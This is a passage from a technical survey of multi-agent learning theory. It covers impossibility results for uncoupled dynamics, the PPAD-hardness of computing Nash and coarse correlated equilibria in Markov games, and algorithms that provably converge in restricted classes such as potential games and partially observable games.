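The obstacle also arises with two players and a pure equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each pick a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be exactly twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. Player 1 knows only its own payoffs, so it cannot rule out that player 2 wants to stay where it is. In that case, player 1 would have to move towards its best reply to reach equilibrium. The same is true of player 2, so both move towards their best replies and drive each other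 outwards, away from the equilibrium.

### Random search and other ways out

An uncoupled player can tell whether it is playing a best reply, since that depends only on its own payoffs and the others' strategies. The players are in equilibrium if all of them are playing best replies, so they can search at random and stop when this happens.

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a deterministic Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. Under their rule, a player repeats its action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the players have played a deterministic equilibrium twice in a row, they never change actions again. After any other history,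 they have some chance of reaching one within a few rounds.

The rule amounts to exhaustive search. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. If only one of these is an equilibrium, the players have to play it twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds on average. Each extra player multiplies that by four. The learners do reach an equilibrium, but slowly. They must also see each other's actions, which independent learners do not.

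Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, as no-regret learning does. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law for coordination, under which the learning process must include coordination if the equilibrium concept does not. Uncoupled rules can also reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. A player who knows that the game is zero-sum can work out the other player's payoffs from its own.

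The 2003 theorem covers only players whose next move depends on the current strategies alone. It does not apply directly to the many learning algorithms that also store averages or tables of values, though none of the previous section's algorithms avoids the problem in every game.

### Dynamics that may use everyone's payoffs

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the requirement that dynamics be uncoupled. Every player's movement may depend on all the payoffs, as long as it is continuous, deterministic and memoryless. Even so, they find a game in which no such dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria, in a strict sense of "converge". Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had introduced the game in 1986:

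| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| **B** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **C** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

The six cells in bold are equilibria. Changing one player's action at a time leads from (A, A) to (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B), (C, A) and back to (A, A). All mixtures of each cell and the next are equilibria too, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

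The space of all pairs of mixed strategies, by contrast, is a solid shape without holes. If the loop attracted everything near it and every starting point flowed to it, the flow would continuously squeeze a solid shape onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing, just as a disc cannot be squashed onto its own rim. Some starting points must therefore not flow to the loop. Milionis and colleagues make this argument exact by using the Conley index to compare the holes in an attracting set with those in the whole space.

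How much this matters depends on the definition of convergence. If both players head straight for (A, A) and stop at any equilibrium they meet on the way, every starting point leads to an equilibrium. But a series of tiny nudges could push the players round the loop from (A, A) to (B, B), and one more nudge would send them back across the middle to (A, A). Milionis and colleagues count this potential cycle as a failure because they require that only equilibria can return to themselves through the dynamics plus arbitrarily small nudges.

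The game is also degenerate. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy with k actions has more than k deterministic best replies, and here all three actions are best replies to B. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and their equilibria are isolated points, so small nudges cannot move the players from one equilibrium to another. Milionis and colleagues prove that in a nondegenerate game, moving straight toward a chosen equilibrium satisfies even their strict definition.

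They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09, and for a set of games that a randomly drawn game has a positive probability of belonging to. The result rules out only dynamics for which the points that can return to themselves are exactly the set of all approximate equilibria. In a nondegenerate game from this set, players can still go straight to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one.

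Heading straight for an equilibrium means knowing where it is. The remaining obstacle is computation.

### PPAD

Nash equilibria always exist, so the usual test of difficulty, whether a computer can decide if a solution exists, does not apply to finding one. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind.

PPAD's defining problem is End of the Line, which Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*. A directed graph has 2ⁿ nodes. One small circuit computes the node after any given node, and another computes the node before it. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. Given one node that starts a path, the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

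Another endpoint must exist because the known path has to end somewhere, but following that path may take far too long. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and the path could run through most of them even if the circuits are tiny.

PPAD contains every search problem that one can translate into End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if one can translate every problem in PPAD into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, an assumption written as P ≠ PPAD, but nobody has proved it.

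Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is also PPAD-complete. Hardness follows immediately because a Markov game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is a matrix game. To prove membership in PPAD, they define a continuous function that takes a joint policy and shifts probability towards actions that would raise an agent's value. Its fixed points are exactly the equilibria, and finding an approximate fixed point reduces to End of the Line. By this measure, adding states does not make approximate Nash equilibria harder to compute, although it does make coarse correlated equilibria harder.

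### Convergent dynamics that are hard to follow

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the 2022 theorem, which two of them helped to prove, needs both a degenerate game and the strict definition of convergence. They then ask whether players could compute each step of a convergent process in polynomial time, however many steps the process takes.

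Unless P = PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a step of the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. A single step gives the direction of a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding the equilibria on a given line takes only polynomial time. In a two-player game, for example, the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in one variable, the position along the line. Computing one step in polynomial time would therefore make it possible to find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

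They also describe less direct dynamics for nondegenerate games, which always have an odd number of equilibria. These dynamics divide the strategy space into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and blend the directions of movement near the boundaries. If there is only one equilibrium, every step points at it, but if there are several, almost no step points exactly at any of them. One could therefore test whether the equilibrium is unique by computing one step from a random point and checking whether an equilibrium lies in that direction. Deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so an efficient way to compute the steps would give efficient randomized algorithms for all of NP.

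A more general result covers dynamics with a Lyapunov function, a measure of progress that changes in one direction at every step until the players reach an equilibrium. If players could compute both the steps and this measure in polynomial time, PPAD would equal CLS, a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any convergent dynamics with efficiently computable steps would imply P = PPAD, with or without a Lyapunov function. The conjecture is open. Efficient steps do not immediately give an efficient algorithm, because the players might need exponentially many of them. The usual proof would construct an algorithm that treats the dynamics as a black box, querying the next step from a few chosen points and using the answers to find an equilibrium. They show that this is unlikely to work. If P ≠ PPAD, an adversary can answer every query with a tiny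 step from a well-known formula, which the algorithm could have computed without the query, and afterwards define convergent dynamics that fit all the answers.

### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria

Linear programming finds a CCE in polynomial time for a matrix game, and also for a Markov game with a fixed number of rounds. Each state in the last round is a matrix game, so one can compute a CCE for each, use the resulting values to set up the round before, and work backwards. The same method finds an approximate CCE in a discounted game, where distant rounds have little effect on total payoffs.

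The resulting policy depends on the round as well as the state. A stationary CCE instead uses the same joint distribution over actions on every visit to a state. One always exists, because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary CCE. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding one is PPAD-hard, even under these conditions:

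- There are two agents, who take turns.
- The discount factor is 1/2.
- The equilibrium can be approximate, with an error below some fixed constant that does not shrink as the game grows.

This version requires that no agent can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the requirement covers only a given distribution of starting states, the problem is still PPAD-hard when the allowed error is inversely proportional to the number of states. For a constant error, the proof relies on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD, which concerns circuits whose gates constrain the values of their wires. Finding values that satisfy every gate is known to be PPAD-hard, and the conjecture is that satisfying almost all of them is too.

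Taking turns makes a CCE as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium, because when only one agent acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. In the keep-or-send game, for example, the only stationary CCE that holds from both states is the stationary Nash equilibrium.

This left open whether the problem becomes easier when the agents' actions can be correlated. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed that finding an approximate stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete in games where both agents influence the rewards but only one, the controller, influences the next state. This holds with two actions per agent and a fixed discount factor. As before, the result for a constant error is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every state, and depends on the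 PCP conjecture if it only has to hold from a given starting distribution.

The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each wire has its own state in the game, and the wire's value is 1 if the second agent usually plays 1 in that state and 0 if it usually plays 0. The second agent earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller. The controller earns 1 whenever the second agent plays 1, and its own action affects its reward only by influencing where the game goes next.

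In a NOT gate, the controller's action 0 in the output wire's state leads to the input wire's state, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. On a scale from 0 to 1 and with γ = 1/16, the input state is worth at least 0.70 to the controller if the input is 1, and at most 0.30 if it is 0. The controller therefore plays 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when the input is 0. The second agent copies this action, and the output is the opposite of the input. Other gates use final states with other values.

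The agents' actions can be strongly correlated in these games, and Farina and colleagues give an example of a CCE that solves the circuit but is not close to a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty therefore does not come from the CCEs all being close to Nash equilibria.

No-regret learning is efficient in the same class of games, but it leads to a different kind of CCE, in which a single shared draw at the start picks a stationary policy for each agent. This draw links the agents' behaviour across states and across visits to the same state, whereas a stationary CCE requires a fresh draw on each visit.

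### No-regret learning in Markov games

In matrix games, no-regret learning is the standard way for agents that learn separately to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Foster and colleagues asked whether it also works in Markov games where agents play many episodes of a fixed length. In this setting, regret compares an agent's total reward with what the best single policy in hindsight would have earned, where that policy may use the history within an episode.

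Treating every policy as an action in one huge matrix game would again be impractical. Keeping regret low against arbitrary opponents is already intractable, so Foster and colleagues asked for less. They wanted an efficient algorithm that gives every agent low regret when all the agents use it. They proved three theorems against it:

| Agents | Policies the agents may use | Assumption | What the theorem rules out |
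|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Those that depend on the state and the round | P ≠ PPAD | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| 3 | Any that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including history-dependent ones | PPAD problems have no efficient randomized algorithms either | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| m | Any | None | Any algorithm that makes fewer than 2^Ω(m) queries about the game |

The notation 2^Ω(m) means exponential in m. The first two theorems apply even if a central computer knows the whole game and chooses every agent's policies, so the difficulty does not come from poor communication or unknown rules. The only restriction on the computer is that the agents randomize independently of each other within each episode.

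### From low regret to a Nash equilibrium

As in a matrix game, if the agents play T episodes with low regret, drawing one of their T joint policies at random gives an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call a CCE sparse if it mixes a small number of joint policies, in each of which the agents randomize independently. If T is the number of policies in the mixture, a sparse CCE with T = 1 is a Nash equilibrium, but a CCE is easy to compute when T is unlimited. They show that finding a sparse CCE is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium whenever T is polynomial in the size of the game.

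Rock-paper-scissors shows why. In a single round, playing each of the three ties with probability 1/3 is a CCE. In a ten-round episode, the corresponding mixture is over three joint policies: both agents always play rock, both always play paper, or both always play scissors. This mixture is not a CCE, because an agent can see from the first round which policy its opponent is using and win the other nine.

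Drawing a new tie in every round would prevent this, because past draws would not reveal the next one. But over ten rounds that is a mixture of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ties, and the number triples with every extra round. If the mixture contains only a few policies, the agents' play soon reveals which one they are using. They are then protected only if they play close to a Nash equilibrium, against which knowing the policy does not help.

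The proof for two agents applies this idea to any matrix game with n actions per player:

1. Build a Markov game in which the agents play the matrix game n times. The state records their previous actions.
2. Run the supposed algorithm to get T joint policies with low regret.
3. Look at what each policy prescribes in each round and state. Each prescription is a pair of mixed strategies for the matrix game.
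4. Test all of these pairs. At least one is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

If none of the pairs were close to an equilibrium, some agent could gain by working out which policy its opponent was using and playing a best reply to it. The agent gives each of the T policies a weight and, after every round, multiplies that weight by the probability the policy assigned to the opponent's actual move. It then predicts the next move with the weighted average of the policies' predictions. The total prediction error, measured by relative entropy, is at most ln T, or about 13.8 for a million policies. Over 10,000 rounds, the predicted probability of any move is therefore off by less than 3 percentage points on average. The agent could then play nearly the best reply in most rounds, which contradicts the low regret.

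If policies can depend on the history, the other agent can notice a deviation and punish it. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this threat can keep the agents playing moves that are not an equilibrium of the matrix game. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a third agent, called the kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the two players and an action. It earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to that action, and the player loses the same amount.

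The kibitzer can always name a best reply, which never earns it less than 0, so the players cannot punish it. If the players were usually far from equilibrium, the kibitzer could profit by predicting their moves as before. So when regret is low, the players must often be close to a Nash equilibrium. To find one, the algorithm has to simulate play with a kibitzer that deviates in this way. The theorem needs the stronger assumption because the simulation is random.

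It is still unknown whether two agents with history-dependent policies face the same obstacle. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of any repeated two-player matrix game, so a proof that they do would need something other than repeated play of a matrix game.

### How long learners need

The theorem for m agents concerns how much information learners need, regardless of their computing power. In each query, an algorithm specifies a round, a state and a joint action, and receives the rewards and next-state probabilities. Foster and colleagues show that for some games in which the numbers of states, rounds and actions per agent are polynomial in m, every algorithm that achieves low regret needs exponentially many queries. In these games, agents that learn only from their episodes need exponentially many episodes.

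In a matrix game, the bound on an agent's regret depends on its own number of actions but not on the number of other agents. The exponential sample requirement therefore comes from playing several rounds in each episode. With a fixed number of agents, an algorithm can estimate the whole game from a polynomial number of samples and then compute a solution. The other two theorems address whether it can do that computation quickly.

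Agents can still find a CCE of a finite-horizon Markov game by other means, such as V-learning, in which they learn separately and then use shared random numbers to combine what they learned. If P ≠ PPAD, the policies they play while learning cannot give all of them low regret. Low regret is possible, however, if each agent is compared only with policies that ignore the history. Foster and colleagues consider it unlikely that agents without any shared randomness could reach a CCE except through no-regret learning, but they do not prove it.

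## Games in which independent learning provably works, 2020 to 2026

The impossibility proofs concern learning rules that must work in large classes of games. Since 2020, researchers have found rules that provably work in smaller classes. Each result restricts the agents' rewards, their influence on the state, or the deviations an equilibrium must withstand, or else lets the agents share some information. Most require every agent to see the state.

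### Zero-sum games with unequal step sizes

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies two players who learn Shapley's zero-sum games by policy gradient. Each player sees the state, its own action and the reward, but not the opponent's action. After each episode, each player estimates its gradient from that episode alone. With equal step sizes, the players can circle the equilibrium, as they do in matching pennies. The paper addresses this by making one player learn much more slowly than the other.

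In matching pennies, suppose both step sizes are tiny but player 2's is 100 times player 1's. When player 1 chooses heads more than half the time, player 2 quickly moves to tails, which pushes player 1's probability of heads back towards 1/2. Soon after that probability falls below 1/2, player 2 moves to heads and pushes it back up. Player 1's probability of heads eventually stays within about 0.05 of 1/2, so no opponent can win more than about 0.1 per round from player 1 on average. Player 2's probability of heads keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

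The fast player always plays close to a best reply, so the slow player in effect reduces its worst-case loss. The slow player doesn't get stuck in a poor local optimum, because a player whose opponent's policy is fixed faces an MDP. In an MDP, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, provided the starting distribution covers the relevant states.

For a target error ε, the theorem uses step sizes proportional to ε^10.5 for one player and ε⁶ for the other. With ε = 0.1 and equal constants of proportionality, the larger step size is about 30,000 times the smaller. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the inverse of the smallest stopping probability, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. The theorem guarantees an average exploitability of at most ε only for the policies of the player with the smaller step size. Getting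 a good policy for the other player requires running the algorithm again with the roles swapped.

The players must also agree in advance which of them will learn more slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether some policy-gradient method works without such an agreement. In their experiments, the extragradient method converged with equal step sizes. In this method, each player takes a trial step, then updates its original policy using the gradient at the point the trial steps reached. Daskalakis and colleagues could not prove that the method converges, even for games with one state, because the condition such proofs usually rely on fails in some of these games.

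### Potential games

In a potential game, one function tracks every agent's incentives. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, with this potential:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent that switches to defecting gains 1 if the other agent cooperates and 2 if the other defects. The potential rises by the same amount as that agent's reward. The potential is highest when both agents defect, which is also where their total reward is lowest, so a potential does not measure how well off the agents are.

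Matching pennies has no potential function. Starting from a mismatch, player 1 gains 2 by switching, then player 2 gains 2 by switching. After each player switches once more, again gaining 2, they are back where they started. A potential function would have to rise by 8 over these four switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ of the starting state and the joint policy such that

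Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every starting state and all policies. Common-reward games qualify, with the common value as Φ.

A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in each state form a potential game. In one example, agent A gets 2 per round in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while agent B gets nothing in state 0 and 2 per round in state 1. Actions do not affect immediate rewards, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the state stays the same if the agents' actions match and changes if they differ. The agents want to be in different states, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. If every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect transitions, the whole game is a Markov potential game.

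The converse also fails. In another example, the agents play a zero-sum game in one state. In the next state, each agent receives the reward the other got in the first, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Their interests coincide over the two rounds because both get the same discounted total.

### Why independent gradient steps climb the potential

The definition implies that each agent's value equals Φ plus a term that does not depend on that agent's own policy. This term disappears when agent i differentiates its value with respect to its own policy, leaving the gradient of Φ. If all the agents simultaneously take gradient steps on their own values, their joint move is a gradient step on Φ. No agent needs to know Φ or see what the others do.

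With a small enough step size, no such step lowers Φ. Since Φ is bounded, the policies must eventually almost stop changing. No agent can then gain much from a small change to its policy or, because each agent faces an MDP, from a large one. The joint policy is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Convergence here relies on the set of policies being bounded. The earlier game, in which two players pick numbers x and y and gradient steps drive them apart, also has a potential, x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy, but the players can lower it forever because x and y are unbounded.

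Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach an error of ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if they know their exact gradients, and 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from sampled episodes. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps with exact gradients and a million times as many with sampled ones. The theorem guarantees that at least one joint policy reached during learning achieves this error, though not necessarily the last. It doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents approach, so in the climbing game they could still both end up choosing b, which gives 7 instead of 11.

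In an experiment with the method, eight agents each choose one of four places. Agents earn more in a place with more agents, and they all rank the places in the same way. But if more than four gather in one place, everyone's reward drops until they spread out with two in each. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places when there was no penalty, and to put two in each place when there was. The step size was 0.0001, more than 6,000 times what the theorem allows. With a step size of 0.001, the agents did not consistently converge.

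### V-learning

General-sum games without a potential call for a weaker goal, such as a CCE. The algorithm in *V-Learning* (2021) works in Markov games with a fixed number of rounds, H. Each agent keeps a value V_h(s), a visit count and a policy for every round h and state s. The values start at H + 1 − h, the most an agent could still earn if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

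1. It draws an action from its policy for the current round and state, and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds 1 to the visit count t and updates the value: V_h(s) ← (1 − α) V_h(s) + α [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β]. The step size α is (H + 1)/(H + t). The bonus β keeps the estimate optimistic, which encourages exploration.
3. It gives the action and the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which returns a new policy for this round and state. A bandit algorithm of this kind is a no-regret learner that sees only the result of the action it took.

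The agent stores no Q-values, which become outdated when the other agents change their policies. An adversarial bandit algorithm does not require an action's results to stay the same, so it can work while the other agents are learning.

The policies at the end of training may still be cycling, so the agents combine policies from the whole of training. They first draw one training episode at random. In the first round, they pick one of the visits to the current state in that round up to the drawn episode, with later visits more likely. Each agent then follows the policy it had at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the cutoff for the next round's draw. With H = 2 and three visits, the step sizes give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from the earliest visit to the latest.

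All agents must draw the same episodes, so they need shared random bits, for example from a seed they agreed on beforehand. If they drew separately, they would combine policies they had never used together. Two players in a zero-sum game can draw separately, because each player's marginal strategy in a coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees that player the value of the game.

The number of episodes is polynomial and depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each. However, the resulting policy needs memory, since what the agents do in a state depends on their earlier draws. In their 2022 paper proving that stationary CCEs are hard to find, Daskalakis and colleagues also gave a decentralized, polynomial-time algorithm that finds a CCE in which behaviour depends only on the round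 and the state. The agents still need shared random bits.

### Regret against policies without memory

V-learning finds an equilibrium but does not keep regret low during training. Liad Erez and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents can have low regret while they learn, without communicating, if they all use the same efficient algorithm. They measured regret only against Markov policies, which depend on the round and the state but not on the history, so the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues do not apply.

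Considering only Markov deviations allows some strange equilibria. In the ten-round game of rock-paper-scissors from the previous section, drawing one tie at the start and repeating it every round is not a CCE, because a deviating agent can remember the first round and beat the repeated move afterwards. If the state does not record past moves, a Markov policy cannot use that information and earns 0 on average, so the same draw is an equilibrium against Markov deviations.

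### One-bit messages

None of these methods lets the agents choose a good equilibrium over a bad one. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, do this with very little communication. Each agent sees the state and its own rewards. The agents divide training into phases, and in each phase every agent does the following:

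1. It picks a deterministic stationary policy at random and follows it for the whole phase, with some exploration.
2. It estimates its own value and the value of its best reply to the others.
3. If it could gain more than a chosen tolerance by switching to the best reply, it broadcasts 0, for "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts 1, for "content", with a probability that rises with its own value, and 0 the rest of the time.

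Each agent counts how often it was using each of its policies when all agents broadcast 1, and eventually commits to the policy with the highest count. All agents can broadcast 1 together only when their policies form an approximate equilibrium, and they do so more often when that equilibrium has higher total welfare.

In the earlier game, two agents get 10 each if both choose A and 7 each if both choose B. If only one chooses A, it gets 0 and its partner gets 8. Independent learners tend towards B. Suppose an agent that has no reason to switch broadcasts 1, meaning approval, with probability 0.5^(10 − u), where u is its reward. When both choose A, both always approve. When both choose B, both approve with probability 1/64. If their choices differ, the agent that chose A would rather switch, so they never both approve. Both agents therefore commit to A.

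The expected loss of welfare compared with the best equilibrium has one term that grows logarithmically with time and another proportional to the exploration rate times the elapsed time. The constants can be very large, because the number of phases in the theorem grows at least with the square of the number of joint policies, other things being equal. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states have about a million joint policies. The method also requires one equilibrium to be strictly better than all the others, because an agent cannot see which policies its partners were using alongside its own.

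### Agents that control separate states

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each agent has a local state that depends only on its own previous state and action. Its reward can depend arbitrarily on everyone's states and actions. The game is a simple kind of POMG, since each agent observes its own state exactly, along with its own actions and rewards, and nothing else.

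Etesami describes each agent's stationary policy by its occupancy measure, the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. The agents' local states are independent, so the joint occupancy measure is the product of the individual ones. If the others' policies are fixed, an agent's average reward is therefore linear in its own occupancy measure, as a player's reward in a matrix game is linear in its mixed strategy. The agents can then use a no-regret method, though they must also learn their own transition probabilities from the same stream of experience.

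The average regret against any fixed stationary policy shrinks as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so average play approaches a CCE. The regret bound depends on the sizes of the local state spaces. Ten robots with 20 positions each have about ten trillion joint positions, but each robot has to learn about only its own 20. The agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game also satisfies variational stability, meaning that the agents' gradients jointly point towards the equilibrium. A general guarantee of convergence to Nash equilibrium is unlikely without such a condition, because these games include matrix games as the case where every agent has one local state.

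### Learning a POMG with one program or shared information

When the agents' observations are noisy as well as private, learning can take exponentially many samples even for one agent. Liu and colleagues exclude the worst cases with the weakly revealing condition. In its simplest form, it requires any two different probability distributions over the hidden states to produce noticeably different distributions of joint observations. The caregivers' game satisfies this condition because crying is more likely when the baby is hungry. The condition would fail if the baby cried equally often whether or not it was hungry. Because the condition applies to joint observations, one well-informed agent is enough to satisfy it.

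Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation keeps every model of the game that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. It estimates the value of each joint policy under the most favourable of these models, computes an equilibrium for the resulting values, plays it, and adds the new data. Training is centralized, with one program controlling all the agents and using all their observations and actions.

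With few agents, the algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium or coarse correlated equilibrium from a polynomial number of samples. It is computationally inefficient because it has to find equilibria over history-dependent policies. Liu and colleagues also prove that learning against opponents the agent does not control is hard if the agent sees only its own observations and actions. Learning becomes feasible if the agent can watch a replay from the opponents' viewpoints after each episode.

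Agents can also share some of their observations while they play. For instance, if each learns the others' observations one round late, their histories differ only in the latest observation, so they have much less to guess about each other. In 2023, Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang used this sharing to learn Nash equilibria of cooperative POMGs in quasi-polynomial time. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that the time required still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

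Quasi-polynomial means that the exponent grows like a logarithm, as in n^(log n). For n = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, this is about 10³⁰, which is far more than any small fixed power of n but far less than 2ⁿ, about 10³⁰¹.

### Independent learning with noisy private observations

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that agents can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium of certain POMGs without sharing anything. Each agent sees only its own observations, actions and rewards. The theorem has five main assumptions:

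- **Private transitions.** Each agent has a local state that depends only on its own previous state and action. Its observation depends only on its local state, and the initial local states are independent.
- **Potential rewards.** In each round there is a function φ of the joint state and action. When one agent's own state and action change, its reward changes by the same amount as φ.
- **Filter stability.** Old information about the local states loses its relevance at a steady rate.
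- **Noisy observations.** Every observation has probability at least β in every local state.
- **Coverage.** The situations that an agent's best reply would lead to are ones the agent also meets often enough while learning.

Private transitions remove the problem of nested beliefs, because an agent can work out its belief about its own state without knowing the others' policies. They also allow the potential φ for each round's rewards to be extended to the whole game. If agent i changes its policy, the others' states and actions keep the same probabilities, so agent i's expected reward in each round changes by exactly as much as the expected value of φ. Adding up the expected values of φ over the rounds therefore gives a potential for the whole game. This argument fails in the example where the agents competed over the next state, because each agent's action changed the state for both.

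### From histories to windows

An agent could still need its whole history to estimate its own state. Filter stability limits this dependence. It requires that when the same action and observation follow any two histories of the same length, the distance between the two beliefs falls to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ > 0. After m − 1 such steps, earlier events can shift the belief by at most (1 − ρ)^(m − 1).

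Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore replace each history by a window of the last m observations and the actions between them. The windows serve as the states of a new Markov game. An equilibrium of that game with error ε is an equilibrium of the original POMG with error at most

ε + 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m − 1),

even if deviating agents may use their whole history of observations and actions. With 100 rounds and ρ = 0.5, a window of 18 observations adds at most 0.61 to the error, when an agent can earn up to 100 in total. With two actions and two observations, there are 2³⁵ windows of this length, or about 34 billion. There are 2¹⁹⁹ histories of 100 observations.

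The new game has only an approximate potential, because the windows lose some information, but the discrepancy shrinks at the same rate. The agents learn as follows:

1. Each agent starts by choosing actions uniformly at random.
2. All agents play a batch of episodes with fixed policies, exploring occasionally.
3. Each agent estimates how its own windows follow one another and what reward it gets on average for each window and action.
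4. It computes the Q-values of its current policy by working backwards from the last round.
5. It shifts a fraction η of its probability in each window to the action with the highest Q-value, and returns to step 2.

If the agents switched completely to their best actions, they could cycle. With a small step size η that shrinks over time, each round of updates raises the potential until the agents are close to an equilibrium. With high probability, at least one of the joint policies they reach along the way is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

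The window length needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy and the size of the problem. The number of samples is exponential in the window length, so it is quasi-polynomial overall. It does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, as long as the coverage condition holds with a moderate constant. That condition is hard to check beforehand because it concerns the policies the agents pass through while learning. The agents exchange no messages, but they must agree in advance to use this algorithm and to update their policies after the same episodes.

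### The two simulations

In the first simulation, two users share a channel for six rounds. Each has a queue that is either empty or holds a packet, and each decides whether to transmit. A user gains 0.3 for transmitting a packet and loses 0.15 for any attempt, and both users lose a further 0.35 if they transmit at the same time. Each user's reading of its own queue is correct only 55% of the time.

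The game is small enough to calculate exactly how much a user could gain by deviating. For every window length from 1 to 6, this gain fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its initial value within about 20 updates and then levelled off. Longer windows led to smaller final gains, except that lengths 5 and 6 gave the same one.

The theory predicts this pattern, but its error bound is too loose to be useful here. When a user waits, the difference between two beliefs about its queue shrinks by a factor of 0.815, but a new observation can enlarge that difference by a factor of up to 1.22. The product of the two factors is 0.996, so ρ is only about 0.004. For a window of five observations, the bound on the added error is about 283, but a user can earn at most 6 in an episode.

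In the second simulation, two robots on a 3 by 3 grid with two walls have ten rounds to reach the same goal through a narrow passage. A robot receives 10 for reaching the goal. Until then it loses 1 per round, or 5 if both robots are in the same square. It sees its true position half the time and a random one otherwise.

Memory improved the robots' total return, which stayed around −19 when they used only the latest observation but rose to about 5.15 with windows of two observations and 5.32 with windows of three. Filter stability does not hold in this game, because a robot that is certain it has reached the goal stays certain, while observations can keep pulling other beliefs away from the goal. There are also too many histories to compute what a robot could gain by deviating. The experiment therefore does not show that the robots reached an equilibrium.

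### The results side by side

| Result | Main restriction | What each agent sees | Equilibrium | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal step sizes | Two agents, zero-sum | State, own action, reward | Nash, for the slow learner on average | Polynomial |
| Markov potential games | One potential for all agents' values | State, own action, own reward | Some Nash equilibrium | 1/ε² steps with exact gradients, 1/ε⁶ with samples |
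| V-learning | Fixed number of rounds | State, own action, own reward; shared random bits at the end | CCE that needs memory | Polynomial |
| Low regret against Markov policies | All agents use the same algorithm | State and own rewards | Correlated equilibrium against deviations without memory | Polynomial |
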